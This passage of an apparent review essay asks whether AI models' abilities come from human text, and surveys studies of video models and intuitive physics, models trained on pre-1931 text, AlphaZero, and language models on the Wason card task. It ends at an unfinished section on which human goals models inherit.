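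The choice of training problems may matter too. If a model never solves a problem, it never gets a reward for it, so training has nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues, at least for training that follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. This is plausible because a model that has mastered easy problems might occasionally solve medium ones, and rewards for those could help it learn to solve hard ones.

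Yue and colleagues leave open the possibility that reinforcement learning can work differently than it did in their experiments. They mention that programs trained this way discover new strategies in games such as Go, and they call for longer training and better exploration. They also studied fairly small models in early 2025, so their findings can't establish where OpenAI's 2026 model got its ability. But the findings make it reasonable to think that most of the reasoning in the models they tested came from pretraining, and therefore from people. The rewards also depended on people, because somebody already knew the answer to every problem in the mathematics training.

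### Deleting a century

The unit distance proof went beyond what people knew, but it began with human ideas such as points, distances and proofs. To find out whether a model could invent ideas like these, researchers would have to remove them from its training data. The closest they have come so far is training a model only on old text.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie*, using English text from before 1931. (This is Nick Levine, not the Sergey Levine who compared training to scanning brains.) Their model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a second model with the same design on modern web pages. It did better than talkie on most tests, even after they removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered, but the two performed similarly on understanding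 language and handling numbers.

Digital computers didn't exist in 1930, so Levine and colleagues gave models trained on the old text a few example programs in the modern language Python and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a small share, far fewer than models trained on the web. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a slight change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus, but that required recognising that decoding reverses encoding. Reversing an operation was a common idea in 1930, so talkie was applying an old idea to a new subject.

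Old text also leaves a model unprepared for later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several models on text from after their cutoff dates, measuring difficulty by the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte (roughly a letter). Models with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930 needed between 19% and 42% more bits for this later text. But Llama 3.1, with a cutoff in 2023, also needed 42% more, so the difficulty isn't limited to models with early cutoffs.

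It is difficult to filter out all text written after the cutoff date. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations because the filter missed some later text. Many of the old books in its training data were also poor machine transcriptions. In a controlled test, learning from such transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as learning from clean copies. If the model fails to invent something, the cause could therefore be bad scanning or the model's small size, much as a failure in a deletion experiment could be due to something other than the deleted sentences.

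Levine and colleagues mention a much harder test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The test is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would show that a model can produce a major new concept. The model would still have learned physics from people, as Einstein did, so the copying argument would remain correct about where the model started. But the unit distance proof already shows that a model that starts from human text can go beyond what people have worked out.

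## Can a general learner gain such abilities without human text?

Talkie and the model that solved the unit distance problem were both first trained on human writing. The strong conclusion of the copying argument is that a general learner could not have acquired language models' abilities without such writing. Researchers can test this by training networks on other data, such as video, simulated planets or a board game.

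These experiments also bear on Tooby and Cosmides's claim that a learner needs a frame for solid objects before it can learn from a scene. A video gives a network only a grid of changing colours. If the network comes to predict that objects will behave as solids, the frame came from either the video or the network's designers. It can be hard to tell which, because in every one of these experiments people point the camera, pick the clips, design the network and decide what counts as success.

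### A camera on a child's head

Some of the video comes from SAYCam, a collection of nearly 500 hours of recordings from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained a model on one child's video and the speech the child heard. One network turned each image into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words. Training made the lists more similar when an image and a word occurred together, such as a ball and the word "ball". To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and several new images, and it chose the image whose list was most similar to the word's. It did about as well as CLIP, then a leading image classifier, which had trained on far more data. It did worse on things that vary a lot in appearance,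 such as toys.

This model was still trained on human language, though not on books or websites. According to *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), the speech in SAYCam is mostly caregivers giving simple instructions and descriptions. A father who says "ball" has already picked the ball out from everything else in the room, so some of the selection the model learns from may be his.

Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, note that caregivers speak rarely and that the thing they name is often hidden in clutter or out of view. Silva and colleagues gave their model a built-in tendency to look for objects first, much like the whole-object assumption that Markman attributed to children. It scored 2.6 percentage points higher on a word test than CVCL, an earlier model that had learned words without that tendency.

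*Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) left out the speech and used only the images from SAYCam, and later work by Orhan, Lake and colleagues found that general-purpose networks could learn useful representations of objects this way. But using these representations for a particular task normally requires more training on labelled examples, which reintroduces human categories. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, add that networks trained on children's video had done much worse than similar networks trained on carefully chosen photographs.

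Aw and colleagues tried to solve both problems. They used 868 hours of video from 34 children, equal to about three months of waking life. Their network receives one full frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. The full frame shows what everything looks like, so the fragments mainly add information about how things have moved.

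The researchers can then find objects without labels. They take a picture of a cup on a table, shift one small patch of the cup, and let the network fill in the rest. If the network has learned that cups hold together, the whole cup moves and the table stays where it is, so the researchers can identify the object as the pixels that move together.

On this task the network rivalled several systems trained on outlines drawn by people. It judged which of two points is farther away with over 90% accuracy. It also scored nearly 100% in most categories of a test about what happens when a hand moves an object, including whether something resting on the object moves too. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

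The physics test was easy in some respects. The network was given the hand's final position, and it passed if its picture was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was. The test also didn't cover object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight.

Aw and colleagues had also built in a good deal of structure. When they hid equal shares of both frames, performance dropped substantially. They also wrote the procedures for extracting objects and depth, and suggest that evolution may have given people brain circuits that do the same job. In their view, which they call "architectural nativism", the learning method and these procedures are innate but knowledge of the world is learned. They think their results challenge the stronger view that babies are born with much of that knowledge.

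A nativist could reply that a procedure for finding whatever moves as a unit is already a large part of a frame for objects. But the procedure would find nothing useful if the network hadn't learned from video that the rest of the cup moves with the patch. So the frame in this case was partly built in and partly learned.

The children also shaped the recordings, because they aimed the cameras. If babies have evolved a tendency to look at hands and moving things, the recordings will show a lot of both. Video from a camera on a child's head is therefore partly a product of an evolved mind, although much less so than a sentence is.

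### Does video teach physics?

Many developmental psychologists believe that babies have core knowledge, meaning innate or very early systems for understanding things such as objects, numbers and other people. Some of the evidence comes from showing babies events that seem impossible. Babies tend to look longer at a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes than at one that comes out the other side.

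Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a similar test to V-JEPA, a model developed at Meta. During training, V-JEPA sees a video with parts missing. It doesn't predict the missing pixels but an abstract summary of them, which another part of the model learns to produce. This lets it ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. After training, the researchers show it the start of a clip and calculate a number they call surprise:

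surprise = average difference between the predicted summary and the summary of what actually happens

The model then gets pairs of clips that are alike except that something impossible happens in one of them. It is right if its surprise is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on a collection of clips called IntPhys, and 66% and 62% on two others. Untrained networks of the same design scored close to 50%, so the design alone did not produce these results. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, still scored over 70% on every property that IntPhys covers. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can learn to understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

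But V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks at detecting when one object passed through another, or when a collision was physically impossible. Solidity is part of Tooby and Cosmides's frame for objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions were too rare in the training videos, or that the model's memory of a few seconds was too short.

People also chose V-JEPA's training videos. It did best when trained on tutorials, such as cooking videos, and someone filming a tutorial tries to keep the important objects in view. A version trained only on short clips of simple actions, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

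Results on a harder test were much worse. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, made clips with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models had been trained on the wrong videos. They trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, which is filmed from a child's view. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for a version of V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video. Neither a child's view nor a huge amount of video was enough for the models to do well. Su and colleagues suspect that children learn partly by moving and seeing what happens,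 which a model that only watches cannot do.

Surprise also may not measure an understanding of physics at all. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) made clips of a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case the ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. V-JEPA 2's average surprise was higher when the ball stopped, both at the opening, where stopping is impossible, and at the platform, where falling through is impossible. Its surprise seemed to depend on how the ball moved and not on whether the movement was possible.

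Xu and Cai (2026) point out in *Probing Where Surprise Happens* that researchers usually average surprise over the whole picture, so a model can get the right answer because of something in the background. They also measured surprise only where and when the impossible event happened. For a V-JEPA model partway through training on children's video, the two measures disagreed on 28.7% of pairs.

The comparison with people needs caution because the high human scores on IntPhys 2 come from annotators with years of experience, while babies see simple scenes much like those in the original IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues' result is therefore relevant to core knowledge, and the comparison with untrained networks makes it hard to dismiss as an accident. The result shows that a general learner can pick up some expectations about objects from video, including that they don't vanish, but not that it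 can acquire everything psychologists include in core knowledge.

### Video models that follow instructions

In June 2025, Sergey Levine took the weakness of video models as a sign that text models had copied the human mind. Three months later, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., 2025) described a much more capable video model, Google's Veo 3. Given a picture and a written instruction, Veo 3 produced an eight-second video. Without special training, it could outline objects, show how a scene would look from a new angle and move a marker through a maze. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

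The model had also picked up human filming habits. When asked to colour each object and fade out the background, it marked the objects more accurately when the new background was green than when it was white. Wiedemer and colleagues think this may be because people often film in front of green screens.

Veo 3 is not a good test of learning without text. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini models, which are language models, wrote captions for Veo's training clips. A language model also rewrites users' instructions before they reach Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so Veo itself probably contributed to solving those. But Veo had learned from captions that already named objects and actions.

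Video models also still struggle with tasks that take several steps. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 27 kinds of task, such as untying a knot. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51 out of 100, and puzzles with explicit rules were the hardest overall. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that video models produce smooth, coherent motion but have trouble with logical constraints.

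One reason may be that video generators commit to an answer early, which makes it hard for them to revise a plan. A typical video generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps, working on all the frames together. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) finds that the reasoning happens mainly over these steps rather than across the sequence of frames, which Wiedemer and colleagues compared to the written steps of a language model's reasoning. In work by He and colleagues, later steps usually polished an early guess without correcting it.

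Luo, Yu and colleagues tested simpler predictions in *The Flip Test* (2026). They made pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box sticks out over the edge of a table, just far enough to fall in one picture but not in the other. A model passes only if it gets both right, so random guessing would score ½ × ½ = 25%. A model that always shows the box staying put would score zero.

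The best of 11 video models scored 18.3%, and none scored more than 5.3% on the simulated scenes. When Luo and colleagues included the correct outcome in the instructions, the best model's score rose to 73.7%. It could usually draw a box falling when told that the box would fall, but it couldn't reliably predict the fall.

They also gave the pictures to a model that answers questions about images in words. Models of this type learn largely from text. They moved objects in the pictures by equal amounts, which changed the outcome in some cases but not in others. The text-trained model changed its answer in 61% of the cases where the outcome changed and 15% of the cases where it didn't. The video models changed their answers about equally often in both kinds of case.

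This supports Levine's view that text gives a model something video doesn't. But a model of the same type, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 56% on IntPhys 2, slightly below V-JEPA 2, so learning from text does not always help with physics. The best video model in the flip test, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, probably benefited from text too, since Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists text among the training data for that line of models.

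Video models may also represent more about physics than their videos show. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, recorded the activity inside three video generators as they processed real clips, then trained a simple classifier on that activity to tell possible from impossible events. The classifier was right 81% of the time for the best generator, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Given only the compressed video that the generators receive as input, it scored 50%. The generators had evidently made information about physics easier to extract, even though nobody trained them to detect impossible events. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that the generators can use this information.

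### Predicting planets without finding gravity

A learner can also make accurate predictions without discovering the simplest explanation for them. Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained why, using a law in which the Sun's pull on a planet weakens with the square of the distance.

The planets' movements contain enough information to work out that law. For a circular orbit of radius r that takes time T, geometry gives:

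acceleration = 4π²r / T²

Kepler had found that T² is proportional to r³ for planets orbiting the same star. Substituting this into the formula makes the acceleration proportional to r / r³, which is 1 / r². The pull therefore falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits to see whether it would learn Newtonian mechanics. The model predicted the planets' future positions very well. But when the researchers tested how it generalised to new tasks, it showed little tendency to rely on the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation.

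*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) considers why this happened even with a model the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of data. It gives a general explanation in its subtitle, *Inductive Biases Guide Learned World Models in Transformers*. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. If the right bias would lead a transformer to Newton's law, the original result applies to one kind of learner, and other general learners might do better. But someone who already knows the law and chooses a bias to suit it gives the learner a hint that Newton didn't have.

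The failure is only limited evidence against empiricism, because almost nobody would discover the law of gravitation from a list of planetary positions, and people can catch a ball without knowing the law. The study also shows how much work text can save a learner. A language model can state Newton's law because Newton and thousands of teachers wrote it down. This transformer had clean data from a simulator and still didn't find it.

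### Learning from the rules of a game

The clearest success without human examples is in board games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules of chess but no human games. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' chess models, which learned by imitating people, it learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

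AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning. A search then tries some of those moves and the likely replies to judge more accurately which move is best. After each game, the program trains the network to match the search and the final result more closely. The improved network makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

AlphaZero is relevant to the argument about the explosion of possibilities. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 30¹⁰, or 590 trillion, ways to play the next ten. Neither AlphaZero nor a person can try them all. AlphaZero learned which ones to ignore without being told, for example, that losing a queen is usually bad. At least in chess, then, a learner can acquire the knowledge that narrows down its choices from experience.

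AlphaZero's designers still gave it the rules, which let it work out the exact consequences of any move without playing it, and every game ends with a clear result. The problems that concerned Tooby and Cosmides lack these features. Nobody can give a child the complete rules of friendship, and the effects of choosing a close relative as a mate may not be apparent for generations. AlphaZero shows that general learning can solve very complex problems when feedback is clear and practice is easy to get, but not that it can solve problems like these.

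### Training on patterns before text

Researchers can also remove human content from only the beginning of training. For example, a network could learn to predict the patterns made by a cellular automaton before it trains on text. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The rule might turn a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and white otherwise. Repeating it can produce intricate patterns that are unrelated to the things people write about.

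If this preparation reduced the amount of text a network needed, it would suggest that text normally teaches some general skills, such as tracking patterns over long distances. A network prepared this way would be a better test of what human content adds. But it would still get its vocabulary and grammar from people, so the experiment could not show that a general learner can acquire language without people.

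### What no learner has reached this way

Without human text, general learners have learned to pick out objects, judge depth, form some expectations about how things move, and play board games extremely well. The visual abilities are harder than the others to reconcile with the claim that a learner needs a complete innate frame to learn anything from a scene. But all these abilities together are a small part of what language models can do.

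Language is a special case, because nobody can learn English without getting it from English speakers in some form. A fairer test would be whether a group of artificial learners trying to cooperate could develop their own language, with something like grammar. The child-camera models don't provide this test, since they learned their words from parents.

None of these experiments tested whether a learner can work out what somebody believes or wants, or notice that somebody is cheating. Aw and colleagues came closest. They found parts of their network that track a person's hand when predicting how an object will move. The network had learned that hands move things, but its task did not require working out why the person wanted the object.

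Outside language models, planning has also been limited to narrow settings. AlphaZero can look many moves ahead, but only in games whose rules it has been given. Veo 3 can solve small mazes, but it was trained with captions and is instructed in words. Neither has planned a wedding or worked out how to persuade a reluctant landlord, which a language model can do, at least in writing.

We would expect this pattern if the strong conclusion of the copying argument were true, but also if researchers had not yet built the right learner. The version of V-JEPA 2 that Su and colleagues tested has about 0.65 billion weights, less than 1% as many as GPT-3. It also could not touch anything, and nobody responded to what it did. We learn less from a failure under these conditions than we would from a success. To properly test Lupyan and colleagues' prediction about networks trained without language, researchers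 would need to give such a network a body, companions and resources comparable to a large language model's.

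## Do language models show patterns attributed to evolved human adaptations?

Evolutionary psychologists think people have an adaptation for detecting cheats. Their best-known evidence is a logic puzzle that people solve far better when it involves catching cheats. Language models have no experience of being cheated, but they train on text by people who do. If that text carries the products of adaptations, models should also solve the puzzle better when it involves catching cheats.

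### A puzzle with four cards

The Wason selection task is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to pick the cards one would have to turn over to find out whether all four follow the rule.

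A card breaks the rule only if it has a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other. The D card might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7 might have a D. The F and the 3 cannot break the rule, whatever is on their backs. The right answer is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3.

One rule in Cosmides's *The logic of social exchange* (1989) is that if a man eats cassava root, he must have a facial tattoo. In her story, cassava root is a prized aphrodisiac. Each card represents one man, with what he eats on one side and whether he has a tattoo on the other.

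| Letters and numbers | Cassava root | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Eating cassava root | Yes |
| F | Eating molo nuts | No |
| 3 | Tattoo | No |
| 7 | No tattoo | Yes |

The two problems have the same logical form, but most people solve the one about cassava root.

### Why Cosmides inferred an adaptation

People might do well on social rules because they already know them. Anyone who has been to a bar can check a rule about the drinking age from memory. Cosmides therefore invented cultures her students could not have known. She also wrote a second story for the cassava rule, in which tattooed men live in a different place from other men and perhaps just eat what is available there. In this version the rule describes a habit, so breaking it would not be cheating.

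In an experiment with 24 Harvard students, 75% chose the right cards when an unfamiliar rule was about an exchange, and 21% did when it was only a description. When the rule was a familiar kind of description, about how people travel to a city, 46% chose the right cards.

To test whether stories about exchange simply help people think logically, Cosmides reversed the rule: "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." A tattooed man who eats something else would break this rule, so the logical choice is to check the man with the tattoo and the man eating nuts. Someone looking for cheats would still check the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo. Of 24 other students, 67% chose the possible cheats and 4% gave the logical answer.

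Cosmides had predicted this from evolutionary theory. An animal that keeps helping others and gets nothing back loses out, so cooperation based on exchange can evolve only among animals that can detect cheats. She concluded that people have specialised procedures for reasoning about exchange, including one for detecting people who take a benefit without giving what is required in return.

Her experiments did not test where these procedures come from. She considered whether people might acquire them by general learning, but thought it implausible because most of the rules people encounter have nothing to do with exchange. People constantly hear descriptions and causal claims, and often find out that they are false. A general learner should therefore become good at checking those too, but people are bad at it. She added that nobody had specified a general learning process that could produce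 these procedures from ordinary experience.

Later research extended the evidence beyond American students. In *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* (2010), Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby report that children can detect cheats by age three or four. They also report the same pattern in every culture where researchers have looked for it, including the Shiwiar, who hunt and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

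### Other explanations for the human results

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed that people learn from experience how permission works, and that exchange is one kind of permission. Cosmides tested this with rules that gave permission but did not offer a benefit in return for giving something up. Between 30% and 45% of her participants solved problems with these rules, compared with 75% to 80% for problems about exchange.

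The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought it might be unfair to compare how people reason about rules and descriptions. Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, argues that a rule about what people must do may differ from a description in structure as well as subject. If one teenager drinks beer, the description "If you are under eighteen, then you drink Coke" is false, but the rule "If you are under eighteen, then you must drink Coke" still holds, and the teenager has broken it. People might find it easier to look for someone who broke a rule than for evidence that a claim is false. Cosmides and Tooby replied in a chapter of *Moral Psychology* that experiments had repeatedly falsified Fodor's alternative explanation.

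Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, doubt that the selection task measures reasoning at all. They think people choose whichever cards seem relevant once they have understood the question. As evidence, they describe two versions of a problem, both with descriptive rules that don't involve an exchange. In one, a prince boasts that everybody of working age in his country has a job. The boast makes readers think of the unemployed, and 70% of participants correctly checked the person of working age and the person without a job. In the other, the prince remarks that people over 65 have no job, and only 25% of participants solved it.

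The same approach can make a selection task about a social rule harder. When the rule was that travellers to East Africa had to be immunised against cholera, 62% of participants chose the right cards to check whether travellers had obeyed it. In another version, where the rule was no longer in force and participants had to find out whether misinformed travellers had obeyed it anyway, only 15% gave the usual answer, and 71% chose the cards of travellers who might have obeyed. Sperber and Girotto attribute this sense of relevance to an evolved mechanism for understanding what speakers mean, but they conclude that the selection task has not tested Cosmides's hypothesis.

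Cosmides and colleagues later changed details that should matter specifically to a cheat detector. People searched for violations much less when breaking the rule would have been accidental, when it would not have benefited the rule-breaker, or when the situation made cheating difficult. This is good evidence that people are not equally alert to every broken rule. It is weaker evidence against Sperber and Girotto, who could say that an accident also seems less relevant than a fraud.

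### Early tests on language models

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, gave the task to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They wrote new problems because the published ones might have been in its training text. Some rules were realistic, such as one requiring passengers leaving the United States to show a passport. Others were arbitrary (cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion) or used invented words like "bem" and "stope".

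*Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2023) reports that Chinchilla solved about half the four-card problems with realistic rules. On problems without realistic rules, it did no better than chance, which is one in six (about 17%) for guessing the right two cards. This resembles the human pattern, but the realistic rules were not all social. One was about fertilising flowers, so the results do not show whether social rules helped or whether any sensible rule would do.

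Dasgupta and colleagues published an expanded version in 2024 that tested more models and gave the same problems to people. Most people scored at or below chance, even on realistic rules. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. Every model also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, but the models' mistakes were somewhat different from people's. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, like D and 3. Models did this less often and more often chose a card like the F.

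Seals and Shalin tested social rules separately from other realistic rules, using 350 problems, 325 of them new. They concentrated on four models with about 7 billion weights each. These models solved about 30% of the problems with realistic social rules. That was better than they did on other realistic rules, but far below the 70% or more that people had achieved in earlier research. The familiarity of a rule made no detectable difference, and Cosmides and colleagues report the same for people.

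The models did much worse when Seals and Shalin switched the two halves of a social rule. So do people, if only the logical answer counts as correct. But Cosmides's students failed by choosing the possible cheats, and a low score alone does not show that the models did the same. Nearly everybody chooses a card from the "if" half of the rule, but the models did so less reliably. Seals and Shalin concluded that human performance only partly predicts the models' biases.

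### Near-perfect scores in 2026

Models improved greatly over the next few years. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, including four developed to reason at length before answering. A deontic rule is one about what people must or may do, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves."

Abe and colleagues started with 20 deontic and 20 descriptive rules, which they drafted with the help of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and then corrected by hand. They made four versions of each by adding "not" to the first half, the second half, both or neither, for a total of 160 problems. A model had to choose exactly the right cards, and it could choose any number of them, so a random selection would be right about 6% of the time. With no worked examples in the prompt, the models scored as follows:

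| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 98% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 68% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 29% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% |

Every model did better on deontic rules. The advantage remained when the prompt included two examples, and when Abe and colleagues asked the five models that had no reasoning training to work step by step. Across these conditions, the advantage ranged from 5 to 45 percentage points. Working step by step raised Llama's deontic score to 84% but lowered the middle-sized Gemma's to 44%.

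The versions with "not" were meant to show why models make mistakes. One possibility is confirmation bias, a tendency to look for cases that fit the rule. Another is matching bias, a tendency to choose whatever the rule mentions and overlook the "not". Under the rule "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must not enter the room," the card to check shows the visitor entering. The rule mentions entering, so matching gives the right answer. If the rule instead says the visitor must enter, the card to check shows the visitor staying out, and matching gives the wrong answer.

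On rules without a "not" in the first half, the smaller gpt-oss model chose the violating card 95% of the time for "must not" rules and 55% of the time for "must" rules. This fits matching bias, which earlier researchers had found in people. Several other models showed it too. The best models made too few mistakes on deontic rules to show much of either bias.

Some of the rules in these problems do not involve an exchange, which makes the results less relevant to cheating. A nurse who puts on gloves is not giving something in return for a benefit, and neither is a guard who has to unlock a door when it is sunny. Cosmides's theory of exchange does not predict better performance on such rules. The models' advantage therefore covers a broader range of rules than the one she reported in people, and is closer to what Cheng and Holyoak would have expected.

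The deontic rules differed from the descriptive ones in subject matter as well as in the word "must". The deontic rules were about visitors, lawyers and guards, while the descriptive ones paired things like prime numbers and lowercase letters. Models might do better with "must", with people, or with situations that are easy to picture. Cosmides avoided this problem by putting the same rule about cassava root into two stories, but Abe and colleagues had no equivalent comparison.

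### What a shared pattern can prove

If the copying argument is right, we would expect models to have an advantage on social rules. People who write about passports, fines and unpaid debts are interested in who might be cheating, so their text connects rules with the people who break them. A model can learn this connection whether the writers' interest came from an adaptation or from experience.

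But the same result weakens the case for an adaptation in people. Cosmides inferred a specialised mechanism from a pattern in people's answers, and then inferred that natural selection had produced the mechanism. Nobody built a cheat detector into transformers, and natural selection did not give them one. If a transformer can still show the pattern, the pattern alone does not prove that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats.

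Dasgupta and colleagues found that models, like people, are more willing to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. Evolved social reasoning could not easily explain this, so they suggest that one general explanation might cover both this effect and the one attributed to social reasoning. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that found comparable effects across many rules of inference, and says their mechanisms are still poorly understood.

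A model might also have developed a specialised mechanism in training, as the general-purpose vision model mentioned earlier did for faces. Finding one would support Cosmides's inference from the pattern to a mechanism, but it would undermine her inference from the mechanism to natural selection, because the model's mechanism would have come from learning.

Pretraining also partly answers her complaint that nobody had specified a suitable learning process. Its steps are fully specified, and researchers can control its input. However, she asked for a process that starts from ordinary experience, and a language model starts from text by people who already look out for cheats. A nativist can accept that children might learn this habit from adults and still ask how anybody first acquired it.

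Dasgupta and colleagues leave open whether models copy people's habits of reasoning or arrive at them independently. People mostly reason about believable situations, and models mostly predict text about believable situations, so relying on expectations may help both. The model studies so far cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Cosmides still has evidence that does not depend on the basic pattern. She predicted how people would answer the switched rule, and their answers are hard to explain as a general improvement in reasoning. Results from young children and the Shiwiar also support her, but less decisively, because people exchange things in every known culture, so children everywhere could learn about cheating early. The model results make her conclusion less secure, but they don't show that it is wrong.

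### Human nature or local custom?

If models have copied something that all people share, it should appear whichever culture their training text comes from, whereas copying local customs should make them resemble some populations more than others. A model can show both patterns. GPT-4 arranged colours in the same wheel that people generally perceive, but it divided the blues differently in English and in Russian.

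The card experiments cannot yet separate the two, partly because it is unclear which people a model should be compared with. Three quarters of Cosmides's Harvard students solved an exchange problem set in a culture that doesn't exist, while most participants in the expanded study by Dasgupta and colleagues did no better than chance on everyday rules. A model that solved half of these problems would do worse than the Harvard students and better than the other group. Education matters too, although even academic mathematicians solve the abstract version less than half the time.

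A better comparison would give the same problems to people in many countries and to models trained on different languages. It would need to include people like the Shiwiar, who have probably written very little of any model's training text. If a model matched American students but not the Shiwiar, it would have copied a pattern that not all people share.

Researchers can also look for evolved tendencies in how people retell stories. In a transmission chain, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. If natural selection made people especially attentive to danger and to each other's relationships, details about a snake or a love affair should survive more retellings than the colour of the curtains.

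Models can retell stories too, but the details they keep would be as ambiguous as the cards they choose. Writers often write about snakes because readers find them interesting, so a model could learn to keep the snake in a story without having anything like fear. To show that the preference was common to all people, researchers would also have to find it in chains of retellings from different cultures and in models trained on those cultures' languages.

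### What a fair test would need

Models may also have seen the answers in training. Psychologists have been publishing the selection task for about sixty years, often with the solution and a remark that people do better on social rules. Cosmides's cassava problem is also online. All three teams wrote new problems, but a model can recognise a puzzle about four cards even if the rule is new. Abe and colleagues name exposure to such problems as a possible cause of their results and say future work should examine it.

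Having seen the answers in training does not obviously explain why models do better on the versions with social rules, because the version with letters and numbers is the most famous. A model that had never encountered the task would still allow a cleaner test. Talkie, which was trained on text from before 1931, could have learned of the task only if later text got past its date filter, but it may be too weak to solve any version. Researchers could also delete every discussion of the task from a modern training set and train a new model on the rest.

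The problems should differ in one detail at a time. The same rule could appear in a story where people must give something up to get a benefit, one where they only need permission, and one where nobody has to do anything. Researchers could then make the violation accidental or make cheating difficult, as Cosmides and colleagues did in their experiments with people.

Switched rules would be especially informative, because following logic means choosing different cards than looking for cheats does. Researchers would need to report which cards a model chose, not only how often it was right. A strong reasoning model may give the logical answer every time and so lack the human pattern because it is better at logic than people.

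None of this would show whether a model had a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Researchers would have to find the parts of the network that are active when it detects a cheat, disable them, and see whether it could still solve equally difficult problems about other rules. They could also examine copies of the model saved during training to find out when those parts took on that role and which kinds of text led to it.

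## Which human goals could a model inherit from text?

A model that solves Cosmides's problem about cassava root has an ability that people use to catch cheats. People who catch a cheat also tend to get angry and want something done about it. A model could copy the ability without getting angry or wanting anything done.

Abilities are easier than goals to copy from text. A model has to do a calculation in some form to reliably predict its last line. But to predict that a hungry man will open the fridge, it only has to know what hungry people do, which doesn't require wanting food.

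### What text leaves out

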